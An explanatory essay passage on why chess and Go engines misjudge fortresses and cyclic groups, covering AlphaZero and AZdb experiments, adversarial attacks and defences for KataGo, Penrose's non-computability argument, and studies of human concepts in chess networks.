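All ten players were stronger than AlphaZero, by 21 to 30 Elo points. Player 0 was the best overall, scoring 54.25% against AlphaZero, a lead of 29.6 Elo, but it was not the best in any opening. Choosing a specialist for each opening raised the score to 57.18%, a lead of 50.3 Elo. Choosing the best player after the games gave the upper limit of 58.6%, a lead of 60.3 Elo.

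So about 30 of the 50 points came from training as a team, and 20 from choosing specialists. The choice was easier here than in the puzzles because, for each game, the researchers could look up how the ten players had scored in the same opening in the other 499 repetitions, instead of relying on the players' own estimates. There is no such record for a fortress the team has never seen.

### Starting practice games from the puzzles

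Zahavy's team also tested whether AlphaZero fails on these positions because they are unfamiliar. They retrained it, starting half its practice games from the normal position and half from a randomly chosen puzzle. They didn't give it the solutions, so it had to find them by playing both sides, as KataGo did when its developer added positions with rings.

AlphaZero's score rose from 3.6% to 96.2% on the Penrose set and from 11.8% to 76.5% on the Challenge set. The researchers then added starting positions from later in the Challenge puzzles, which raised the Challenge score to 88.2%. More random moves early in the practice games raised it to 94.1%. When they also started some games with the fifty-move count already high, so that a draw was closer, AlphaZero solved the whole Penrose set.

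The low initial scores may partly reflect the lighter training used for this experiment, since the fully trained AlphaZero solved 40.9% of the Penrose set with the same number of simulations. A rise from 41% to 96% would still be large. The sets may also have changed between measurements, because 3.64% corresponds to two positions out of 55, not 53, and the Challenge scores fit a set of 17 puzzles, not 15.

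Before practice, the value network predicted that White would win from the original Penrose position, but after a search it predicted that White would lose. After practice, both estimates correctly gave a draw if White moves the king and a loss otherwise. A network of this design can therefore learn to evaluate the position correctly. Zahavy and colleagues conclude that the obstacle is unfamiliarity and too little exploration, and that such puzzles are not beyond computation.

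To test how far the learning carried over, the researchers held back 17 positions chosen at random and trained AlphaZero on the other 36. It solved 15 of the 17. This is weak evidence of generalization, because the training positions included close variations of the test positions, and a program that always answered "draw" would be expected to do about as well.

A harder test used the original Penrose position and all its variations, again 17 positions, none of which AlphaZero had seen in training. It had trained on the second Penrose position, its variations and all the other fortresses and blocked positions in the set. It solved only two of the 17. Since 15 of them are draws, the network had not learned to evaluate blocked positions as draws, or why they are drawn.

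Unfamiliarity therefore explains well why AlphaZero fails on a particular fortress, because practising that fortress or a closely related one fixes the failure. But practising 36 positions did not teach it a concept that applied to a new kind of fortress. KataGo had a similar problem with rings, although it improved on some that it had not practised. The chess experiment used the lighter training setup and few positions, so a larger network that practised on thousands of fortresses might generalise better. Leela recognised a fortress against Stockfish, which is some reason to expect this.

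### Whether diversity supplies the missing concept

Zahavy's team argues that each AZdb player experiences different games, so a strange position is less likely to be unfamiliar to all of them. Some, but not all, members solved Penrose's two positions without practising on them. Allison Liemhetcharat, a computer scientist interviewed for Quanta Magazine's *AI System Beats Chess Puzzles With ‘Artificial Brainstorming’*, gives much the same explanation but doubts that diversity will completely solve the problem of generalisation.

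This explanation doesn't require any player to have the concept of a fortress. A player that favours closed positions might have learned that they are often drawn, and another might give cautious estimates whenever few pieces can move. Either habit could produce the right answer in the Penrose position but the wrong one in a similar position where the attacker can break through.

The Penrose set's scoring makes such accidental successes more likely. The only possible answers are win, draw and loss, so if ten players guessed at random, at least one would be right 98% of the time. For nine of the ten players, the search also mixes the bonus for unusual placement into its estimate, which could push a wrong estimate into the range that counts as a draw, or a correct one out of it. This makes it more striking that 45% of the positions were not solved by any of the players.

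Zahavy told Quanta Magazine that the agents could agree on these positions. The published totals show that the players often gave similar answers, but that many of the shared answers were wrong. Better evidence of a concept would be a single player that solved a fortress and all its drawn variations, and also recognised the winning ones. The totals don't show whether any AZdb player did this.

The reward for diversity may also be too crude to produce many fortresses. It is based on how often each piece stands on each square, averaged over many games, whereas a fortress depends on how the pieces stand together at one moment. Two players could have their pawns on the same squares equally often, while only one of them regularly locked those pawns into a wall, and the reward would not reflect this difference.

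### Populations as a defence in Go

The AZdb experiments were all in chess, but researchers have also proposed diverse training as a remedy for cyclic attacks in Go. Tseng and colleagues, who suspect that self-play is a cause of the weakness, say their experiments exposed a need for diversity in training and for defences that generalise from fewer examples.

None of the three defences tested was a diverse team. Iterated adversarial training came closest, since the engine faced a series of attackers. But each attacker was trained from the previous one, and all of them attacked cyclic groups.

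Adam Gleave, who also worked on the KataGo attacks, had already tested a population of opponents as a defence in simpler games. In *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, Czempin and Gleave (2022) trained one main player against many opponents at once. The opponents had the same design and goal, and differed only in their random starting weights. After training, the researchers froze the main player and trained a new adversary against it, much as Wang's team did with KataGo.

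One of the games was Laser Tag, in which two players on a grid score points by hitting each other with a beam. Against a player trained by ordinary self-play, an adversary started winning after, on average, less than 60% of the victim's training time. It took longer when the victim had trained against a population of 20 to 80 opponents. Larger populations generally gave more protection, although the results varied a great deal between runs.

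In the other game, Simple Push, one player must infer which of two landmarks is the target from its opponent's movements. The population also helped here, but increasing it beyond two opponents made no significant difference. Adversaries could exploit players trained by self-play only after the researchers gave the players a way to send each other meaningless signals. The game may have been too small to offer many different attacks.

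The method takes a lot of computation because each opponent trains for as long as the main player. With 20 opponents, training takes 21 times as much computation. KataGo's May 2024 Go network took about 41,500 GPU-days to train, and 20 opponents would raise that to roughly 870,000. AZdb avoids most of this extra training computation by putting all its players in one network, but it still has to run a separate search for each player when it chooses a move.

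Copying AZdb directly might not help much against cyclic attacks. Its reward would encourage Go players to put stones on different points, but whether stones form a ring depends on how they connect. The selection rule could also make matters worse, because it favours high estimates. KataGo often estimates its chance of winning at above 99% when its ring can no longer be saved. If only one player in a team of ten evaluated the ring correctly, its estimate would be lower, so the rule would choose one of the other nine.

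Choosing the most pessimistic player would avoid that mistake, but the team would then respond to every false alarm. A diverse population might be more useful in training, where some players could learn to attack rings and others to defend them. The players would still need a reason to build rings, and a general preference for variety may not give them one.

### Generating puzzles that surprise an engine

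Training from puzzle positions worked well for the positions used, but people had to collect those positions by hand. Several members of the AZdb team later worked on a program that composes chess puzzles, described in *Generating Creative Chess Puzzles* (Feng, Veeriah and colleagues, 2025). The program was meant to produce puzzles that people would find creative, not to repair engines. Each puzzle was supposed to have a single solution that looks bad at first sight.

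Feng and colleagues first trained a network with 200 million parameters to imitate puzzles from a set of 4.4 million from Lichess. The network then continued to learn by trial and error, with Stockfish evaluating the puzzles it generated. It received a reward of 1 for a puzzle that passed all the tests, 0 for a legal position that didn't, and −2 for an illegal position.

One test checks that the best move gives a much higher chance of winning than the second-best. Another measures how counter-intuitive the solution is, mainly by how long Stockfish has to search before its evaluation settles near the final value:

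$$t^* = \min\{t : |V_T - V_t| \le \varepsilon\}$$

Here $V_t$ is Stockfish's evaluation after an amount of search $t$, $V_T$ is its evaluation at the end of the longest search, and $\varepsilon$ is a small margin. A high $t^*$ means Stockfish misjudged the position for a long time. The score also gives a little weight to solutions that don't capture material. The researchers tuned these weights on 84 positions that people had labelled as counter-intuitive or not.

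At first the network repeatedly produced one puzzle that earned a high reward, so the researchers rewarded only puzzles that differed enough from earlier ones. They also had to stop the network from adding extra queens and knights. It sometimes made a position harder for Stockfish by giving the defender a series of pointless checks.

The share of generated positions that had a unique, counter-intuitive solution rose from 0.22% to 2.5%, slightly above the 2.1% among the Lichess puzzles. Eight strong players rated the creativity of ten puzzles from each of four sources from 0 to 3. Puzzles the program selected automatically averaged 2.10, compared with 1.70 for Lichess puzzles and 2.39 for puzzles from books. A booklet of generated puzzles that people helped select averaged 2.48. Colodro (2025), in *Evaluating AI chess compositions*, reports that three experts who reviewed the booklet were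 generally positive, but found some puzzles too simple and lacking the depth of the best human compositions.

This method is poorly suited to finding fortresses that Stockfish misjudges, because it treats Stockfish's evaluations as correct. If Stockfish scores a fortress as +7 after both a short search and a long one, the position counts as intuitive. The Penrose position would also fail the test for a unique solution, since four moves draw. The generator could reward a fortress only if Stockfish eventually found the draw and just one move led to it.

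The method may work better for cyclic groups. Feng and colleagues suggest that their comparison of short and long searches would work in Go, though they did not try it. With much more search, KataGo found a winning move in most of the positions that Pelrine took from its losses. A generator could look for positions where the short and long searches disagree and supply new cyclic groups for training, without anyone composing the positions or training an attacker to reach them. It would still miss the cyclic groups that KataGo misjudges even after its longest search.

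## What the failures say about engine and human understanding

Researchers and programmers largely agree on how engines fail at cyclic groups and fortresses, but they disagree about what the failures mean. Some conclude that engines lack concepts that people have. Others reply that engines learn whatever wins games, and that these positions are too rare to matter much. Roger Penrose goes further and concludes that human understanding is not computation.

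### A shape that engines fail to represent

Tseng and colleagues write that the best Go engines "fail to represent a feature (cyclic shapes)" that amateurs learn easily, even after training on many positions where the shape decides the game. Their main evidence is that retrained networks kept losing to new cyclic shapes that people find no harder than the old ones.

"Fail to represent" may be too strong a description of what happens inside the network. When Wang's team compared nearly identical positions with closed and broken rings, a few channels at layer 26 differed sharply. The network's internal values therefore carry some trace of the ring, even if the network then incorrectly predicts which stones will live.

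If Wu's hypothesis about double counting is right, the failure is narrower still. The network would have learned something close to the human concepts of an eye and a liberty, and its versions would work for nearly every group except large rings. One participant in an online discussion with Wu took this as evidence against the idea that some concepts are so natural that every capable learner arrives at them. The participant's reason was that liberties are clearly defined in a game with few rules, yet KataGo seemed to have settled on a slightly different concept. Another participant thought it had almost learned the right one. Either way, a person and an engine could agree about thousands of positions while applying different concepts, and only an unusual position would reveal the difference.

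If engines lack the concept of a cyclic group, training on some cyclic groups should still leave them vulnerable to others that differ only in ways people ignore. A network that trained on a few kinds and then correctly judged both safe and doomed groups of new kinds would count against this view. Chess already provides some evidence against the broader view that engines lack such human concepts, since a Leela network recognised a fortress without anyone having defined one for it.

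### Positions too rare to learn

Wu attributes the Go errors partly to large rings being so rare that the network is barely penalized in training for misjudging them. In zenpawn's forum thread on the Penrose position, H. G. Muller makes a similar point about chess engines, writing that they were "not developed to understand Chess" but to beat other programs that don't understand it much either.

Some people argue that the errors hardly matter. Stockfish can misjudge a blocked position that a beginner reads correctly and still beat every human player. Some of them extend the argument to AI in general, saying that a system could outperform people overall while failing at tasks people find easy.

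Rarity is a good explanation of how the errors arise. If rarity is the cause, practice should remove them, and AlphaZero did learn to solve nearly all of the Penrose set by practising on it. But when the researchers held back the original Penrose position and its variations from training, AlphaZero failed on most of them. Julian Togelius, a computer scientist interviewed by Quanta Magazine, says this is typical of reinforcement learning, which tends to solve the problem it trained on without generalising. Rings are also rare in human games, so rarity can't explain why amateurs judge them better than engines do.

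The main disagreement is about what more training would achieve. In 2023, a commenter on the attack team's post *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* called the cyclic attack a curiosity at best, because new training would almost certainly fix it. Another replied that if nobody found a further weakness, that might be because few people were looking. The second commenter doubted that the first would offer thousand-to-one odds against finding another weakness in 50 researcher-years, and asked for testable predictions.

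The forecast about training has not come true so far. New rings beat the retrained networks, and Wu still considered the underlying problem unsolved in 2026.

The original attack had also surprised many people. A member of the team recalls in the same discussion that about half of those who commented on the project beforehand thought the team was extremely unlikely to find such a weakness, the other half thought one obviously existed, and most on both sides were very confident.

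Whether the errors matter in practice depends on the opponent. Rings seldom appear by accident, but Pelrine could create one in game after game, so their frequency in past games is a poor guide to how often they will appear against an opponent who knows about the weakness. The errors would matter to ordinary users if wrong estimates often changed games or misled people analysing them, but no one appears to have counted how often this happens. In one anecdote, a player judged a puzzle to be a draw because of a fortress ten moves into the line, but the engine did not evaluate it as a draw until the player stepped through its suggested moves. The record of the position has since been lost, so nobody can check the engine's evaluation.

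### Penrose's argument that understanding is not computation

Penrose published the chess position to illustrate a view that rests mainly on mathematical logic. In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved a theorem about formal systems, which are fixed sets of axioms and rules that a computer could follow. For any consistent formal system $F$ that includes basic arithmetic, Gödel showed how to construct a sentence $G_F$ that amounts to "$F$ cannot prove this sentence". $F$ cannot prove $G_F$, so $G_F$ is true.

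The simplest form of the argument against computation starts from the assumption that some system $F$ captures everything a mathematician can establish. The mathematician trusts this reasoning, accepts that $F$ is consistent, and concludes that $G_F$ is true. But $F$ cannot prove $G_F$, so it does not capture everything the mathematician can establish. Since $F$ could be any system, no program can match the mathematician's understanding.

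The usual objection concerns the step where the mathematician accepts that $F$ is consistent. For ordinary systems, $F$ itself can prove

$$\text{Con}(F) \rightarrow G_F$$

which says that if $F$ is consistent, then $G_F$ is true. The mathematician's only advantage is knowing that $F$ is consistent. If $F$ were a complete description of a human mind, it might be far too long for anyone to check, and people do make contradictory mistakes. A person's reasoning could therefore be a computation without that person being able to prove it consistent. This does not settle the whole debate. Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, points out that Penrose's book *Shadows of the Mind* contains a second, separate argument, which most readers had ignored and which Chalmers finds more interesting.

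The chess position is meant to illustrate the contrast between human minds and computers. GE quotes Penrose as saying that the human mind achieves things that "even the most powerful supercomputer cannot". Futility Closet's *Black and White* (2020) reproduces remarks by James Tagg, who co-founded the Penrose Institute and added that a person needs very little energy to see what White must do.

But a computer could in principle work out any chess position. Chess has a finite number of positions, so a complete tablebase would settle them all. Building one would take far too long, but Penrose's claim is about what no program could do even with unlimited time. At most, the position could show that people have a much more efficient method.

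Even this is doubtful for the Penrose position. Muller thought an Arduino Uno, a cheap hobbyist circuit board, could probably solve it with suitable software. The program would only need to start by checking which pieces block which others. *Roger Penrose AI skepticism* (2021), a critique of a talk in which Penrose used a chess position, also finds the arguments for non-computability unconvincing.

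A defender of Penrose could answer that Muller, not the program, would have understood the position, since Muller knew what to check. That objection is reasonable for a program written for one puzzle, but weaker for AlphaZero, which learned to evaluate the position correctly by playing from it, without being given the answer. Zahavy suspects that AI systems would become more creative if they considered more options. Quanta Magazine observes that this would make creativity a computational problem.

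The comparison with people was also unfair. The institute's announcement told readers that White could draw and might even win, whereas an engine receives only the position. According to ChessBase's Frederic Friedel, the position itself gives people another clue, because it is so obviously contrived that they start by asking which black pieces can move at all. The institute hoped to scan the brains of the fastest solvers for signs of insight. A better comparison would mix drawn positions with lost ones and not tell people which were which.

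Penrose's view predicts that people understand some things that no possible program can. A position stops being a candidate example once any program judges it correctly, as AlphaZero did here after practice. But an engine's failure can't confirm the view, because a different program might succeed.

### Rules, explanations and examples

People seem to approach these positions differently from engines. They can reason from a rule that covers every continuation, as in the proof that the locked position from Tsvetkov's list is a draw. A standard engine mostly compares the results of particular lines, although programs can also use such rules, as in Muller's proposal.

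People can also learn from an explanation. Tseng and colleagues write that players can understand the cyclic attack, repeat it, and easily tell novices how to defend against it. For the main variants, the advice is to capture the stones inside the ring before the ring runs out of liberties. KataGo can't learn from verbal advice, so its developer has to supply positions where the advice applies, and the network may learn something narrower than the advice from them.

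The evidence for this difference is mostly the team's own judgement. No one appears to have given novices the explanation and then tested them on different rings. If novices learned to defend one ring and then failed on the next, the contrast with engines would largely disappear.

There is better evidence that people can adapt the attack to new opponents, since Pelrine beat Leela Zero far more often than the trained adversary did. In the discussion of the team's post, Wu offers an explanation based on observing other people's games, not on measurements. The adversary seems to have memorised sequences that work against one particular network, and it often blunders after reaching a won position because that network is unlikely to punish it. People are less reliable at first, but once they are winning they usually close off the opponent's remaining chances, and Wu's impression is that what they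 learn transfers better.

### Human concepts inside chess networks

Engines do learn many human concepts. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) tested this with probes, simple formulas that researchers fit to a network's internal numbers to predict whether a concept is present. After training, the probes could accurately predict many human chess concepts, although AlphaZero had never seen a human game. Many became predictable at about the same stage of training, when AlphaZero's opening knowledge was also developing quickly.

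*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) found more mixed results in a 270-million-parameter transformer that plays at grandmaster level. Probes detected concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but with only 50% to 65% accuracy in deeper layers. If half the test positions contained the concept, guessing would score 50%.

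The drop doesn't prove that the network discards the concept, because deeper layers may combine it with other information in a form that the probe can't read. A successful probe is also limited evidence, because a network can contain information about a concept without using it to choose moves. But these results make it hard to argue that engines learn nothing like human concepts. Control of the centre matters in nearly every game, whereas fortresses and large rings seldom occur, which fits the view that networks learn the concepts their games reward.

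### Concepts that AlphaZero taught to grandmasters

Engines also have concepts that people lack. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for such chess concepts in AlphaZero and tried to teach them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

The researchers treated a concept as a list of weights, $v$, one for each of the network's internal numbers in a given layer. For a position whose internal numbers are $z$, the concept's score is

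$$s(z) = \sum_k v_k z_k$$

They compared AlphaZero's preferred line of play with worse lines from the same search, and looked for weights on its internal numbers that scored the preferred line higher at each step. Of these, they chose the set with the smallest total absolute value, which makes most of the weights zero. In an invented example with three internal numbers, the preferred line gives (3, 1, 2) and a worse one gives (1, 1, 4). The weights (1, 0, 0) score them 3 and 1, so the first number alone distinguishes them.

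To find advanced concepts, the team used positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, preferred different moves. They then checked whether each concept could be taught to an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version's move in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on the rest. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

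A second filter, for novelty, tested whether patterns from AlphaZero's own games could reconstruct each remaining concept better than patterns from grandmasters' games. It rejected 27.1% of those concepts. The researchers ran both sets of games through AlphaZero's network. By this measure AlphaZero's games were more varied, with 8,269 independent patterns in one late layer compared with 7,857 for the human games. But the comparison could miss any idea in the human games that the network doesn't represent, so it can't measure how much human players understand that AlphaZero doesn't.

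Each grandmaster first tried four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's solutions and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. The researchers never named or explained the concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Solved before study | Solved after study |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
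| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

Overall, the share of puzzles solved rose from 25% to 47%. Results improved for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and got worse for two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, because eight gains, three ties and two losses with a net gain of 11 puzzles imply a standard error of at least 0.32 by the usual formula. At 0.32, the improvement would still be statistically significant, but by a smaller margin.

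The larger problem is that no comparison group studied unrelated puzzles, so the grandmasters may have learned only to look for surprising moves. The researchers acknowledge this possibility but think players this experienced are less prone to it. The network experiments did include a comparison, and student networks trained on a concept's own positions improved much more than those trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. The study therefore gives good evidence that the concepts can be taught to networks and preliminary evidence that they can be taught to people.

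Neural networks may also be able to learn from a few good examples, as people do. In one experiment, a student network made 50 passes through a small set of positions illustrating a concept. It then played that concept's test positions as well as it would have after 10,000 to 250,000 steps of ordinary self-play. A stronger network had supplied the right moves, whereas KataGo has no such help when it practises cyclic groups. The results also cover only concepts that passed the researchers' filters. Even so, they suggest that slow learning comes partly from self-play rather than from neural networks themselves.

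### Human blind spots from the engine's side

Before they studied the solutions, the grandmasters missed AlphaZero's move in 39 of 52 puzzles. In one, a grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it to a more advanced square, which provoked Black into pushing a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pushed pawn weakens Black's king, so several moves later White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still have the better position, whereas White would be losing if the pawn had not moved.

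This resembles the pairs of positions that researchers use to expose engine errors, where one small change either should or shouldn't alter the verdict. Here the engine identifies the detail that matters, and a world-class player overlooks it. The human errors also seem to follow a pattern. Schut and colleagues suggest that people have fixed expectations about which ideas apply in a position, while AlphaZero puts less weight on material and switches more readily from one side of the board to the other. In another puzzle, AlphaZero's plan included a pawn move in front of its own king, which a grandmaster described as "not natural". Like engines, people rely on rules that usually work and make mistakes in positions where those rules fail.

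The grandmasters' puzzles were harder than the problem KataGo fails, however. The researchers looked for concepts in positions where even a slightly weaker AlphaZero preferred another move, and the grandmasters called the puzzles very complicated. An amateur can work out whether KataGo's ring is doomed by counting. A closer human counterpart to KataGo's mistake would be an error that an engine can refute almost at once.

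Reversing Tseng's test of human robustness would reveal many errors of this kind. If an observer could hand some of a person's moves to an ordinary engine, almost anyone would get better results, in everyday positions as well as strange ones. By that standard, people have far more blind spots than engines do. Human blind spots attract less attention because other people share and expect them. People can also change their play after one loss, whereas a released version of KataGo has the same weakness in the next game.

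### Whether KataGo is superhuman

The attacks also started an argument about whether Go engines should be called superhuman. An early version of the attack paper, *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs*, claimed a win rate above 50% when KataGo searched enough to be "near-superhuman". Wang and colleagues had stronger results in the later version, so they changed "professional-level" in the title to "superhuman". A forum post titled *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* argued the opposite, on the grounds that strong human players can beat the strongest programs.

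The two sides measure different things. Let $u(\pi,\sigma)$ be the average result of player $\pi$ against opponent $\sigma$, and let $D$ be a pool of ordinary opponents. Average and worst-case strength are then

$$A(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\sigma \sim D}\,[u(\pi,\sigma)], \qquad W(\pi) = \min_{\sigma} u(\pi,\sigma)$$

Suppose an engine always beats 999 ordinary opponents but wins only 3% of its games against one specialised attacker. If it meets all 1,000 equally often, it wins 99.9% of its games, but its worst-case win rate is at most 3%. Elo ratings reflect the average, so they predict results well against ordinary opponents but poorly against an opponent who has studied the engine's weaknesses.

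KataGo's average play is superhuman. In 2026, the best human player needed a two-stone handicap and much more thinking time to win a match against it. KataGo's worst-case play no longer fits Lee Sedol's description of Go programs as an "entity that cannot be defeated", which CHAI's *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failures Modes* (2023) recalls.

But worst-case strength can't show whether KataGo is better than people, because people do badly by that measure too. A professional who plays KataGo without a handicap will lose almost every game. $W$ is therefore close to the minimum for both KataGo and the professional, although one is plainly stronger.

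Tseng's test avoids this problem by asking whether an ordinary player would have done better than the engine at particular moments in the same game. An engine passes only if its worst play is better than average human play. The researchers borrow the idea of a person with "ordinary skill in the art" from patent law, and the standard can be set at the level of an amateur, a professional or a world champion. A better human move counts only if the player chooses it deliberately. Some beginners are protected from the cyclic attack because they rush to capture stones that are already dead, but they would lose that protection as they improved.

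The researchers judged that KataGo failed even the easiest version of this test in 2024. No one appears to have repeated it on the 2026 networks. To pass, KataGo would have to avoid every blunder that an ordinary player would reliably avoid, against any attacker trained with a reasonable amount of computation. More wins over professionals would not be enough, because the rings it misjudges seldom arise when professionals play normal Go.
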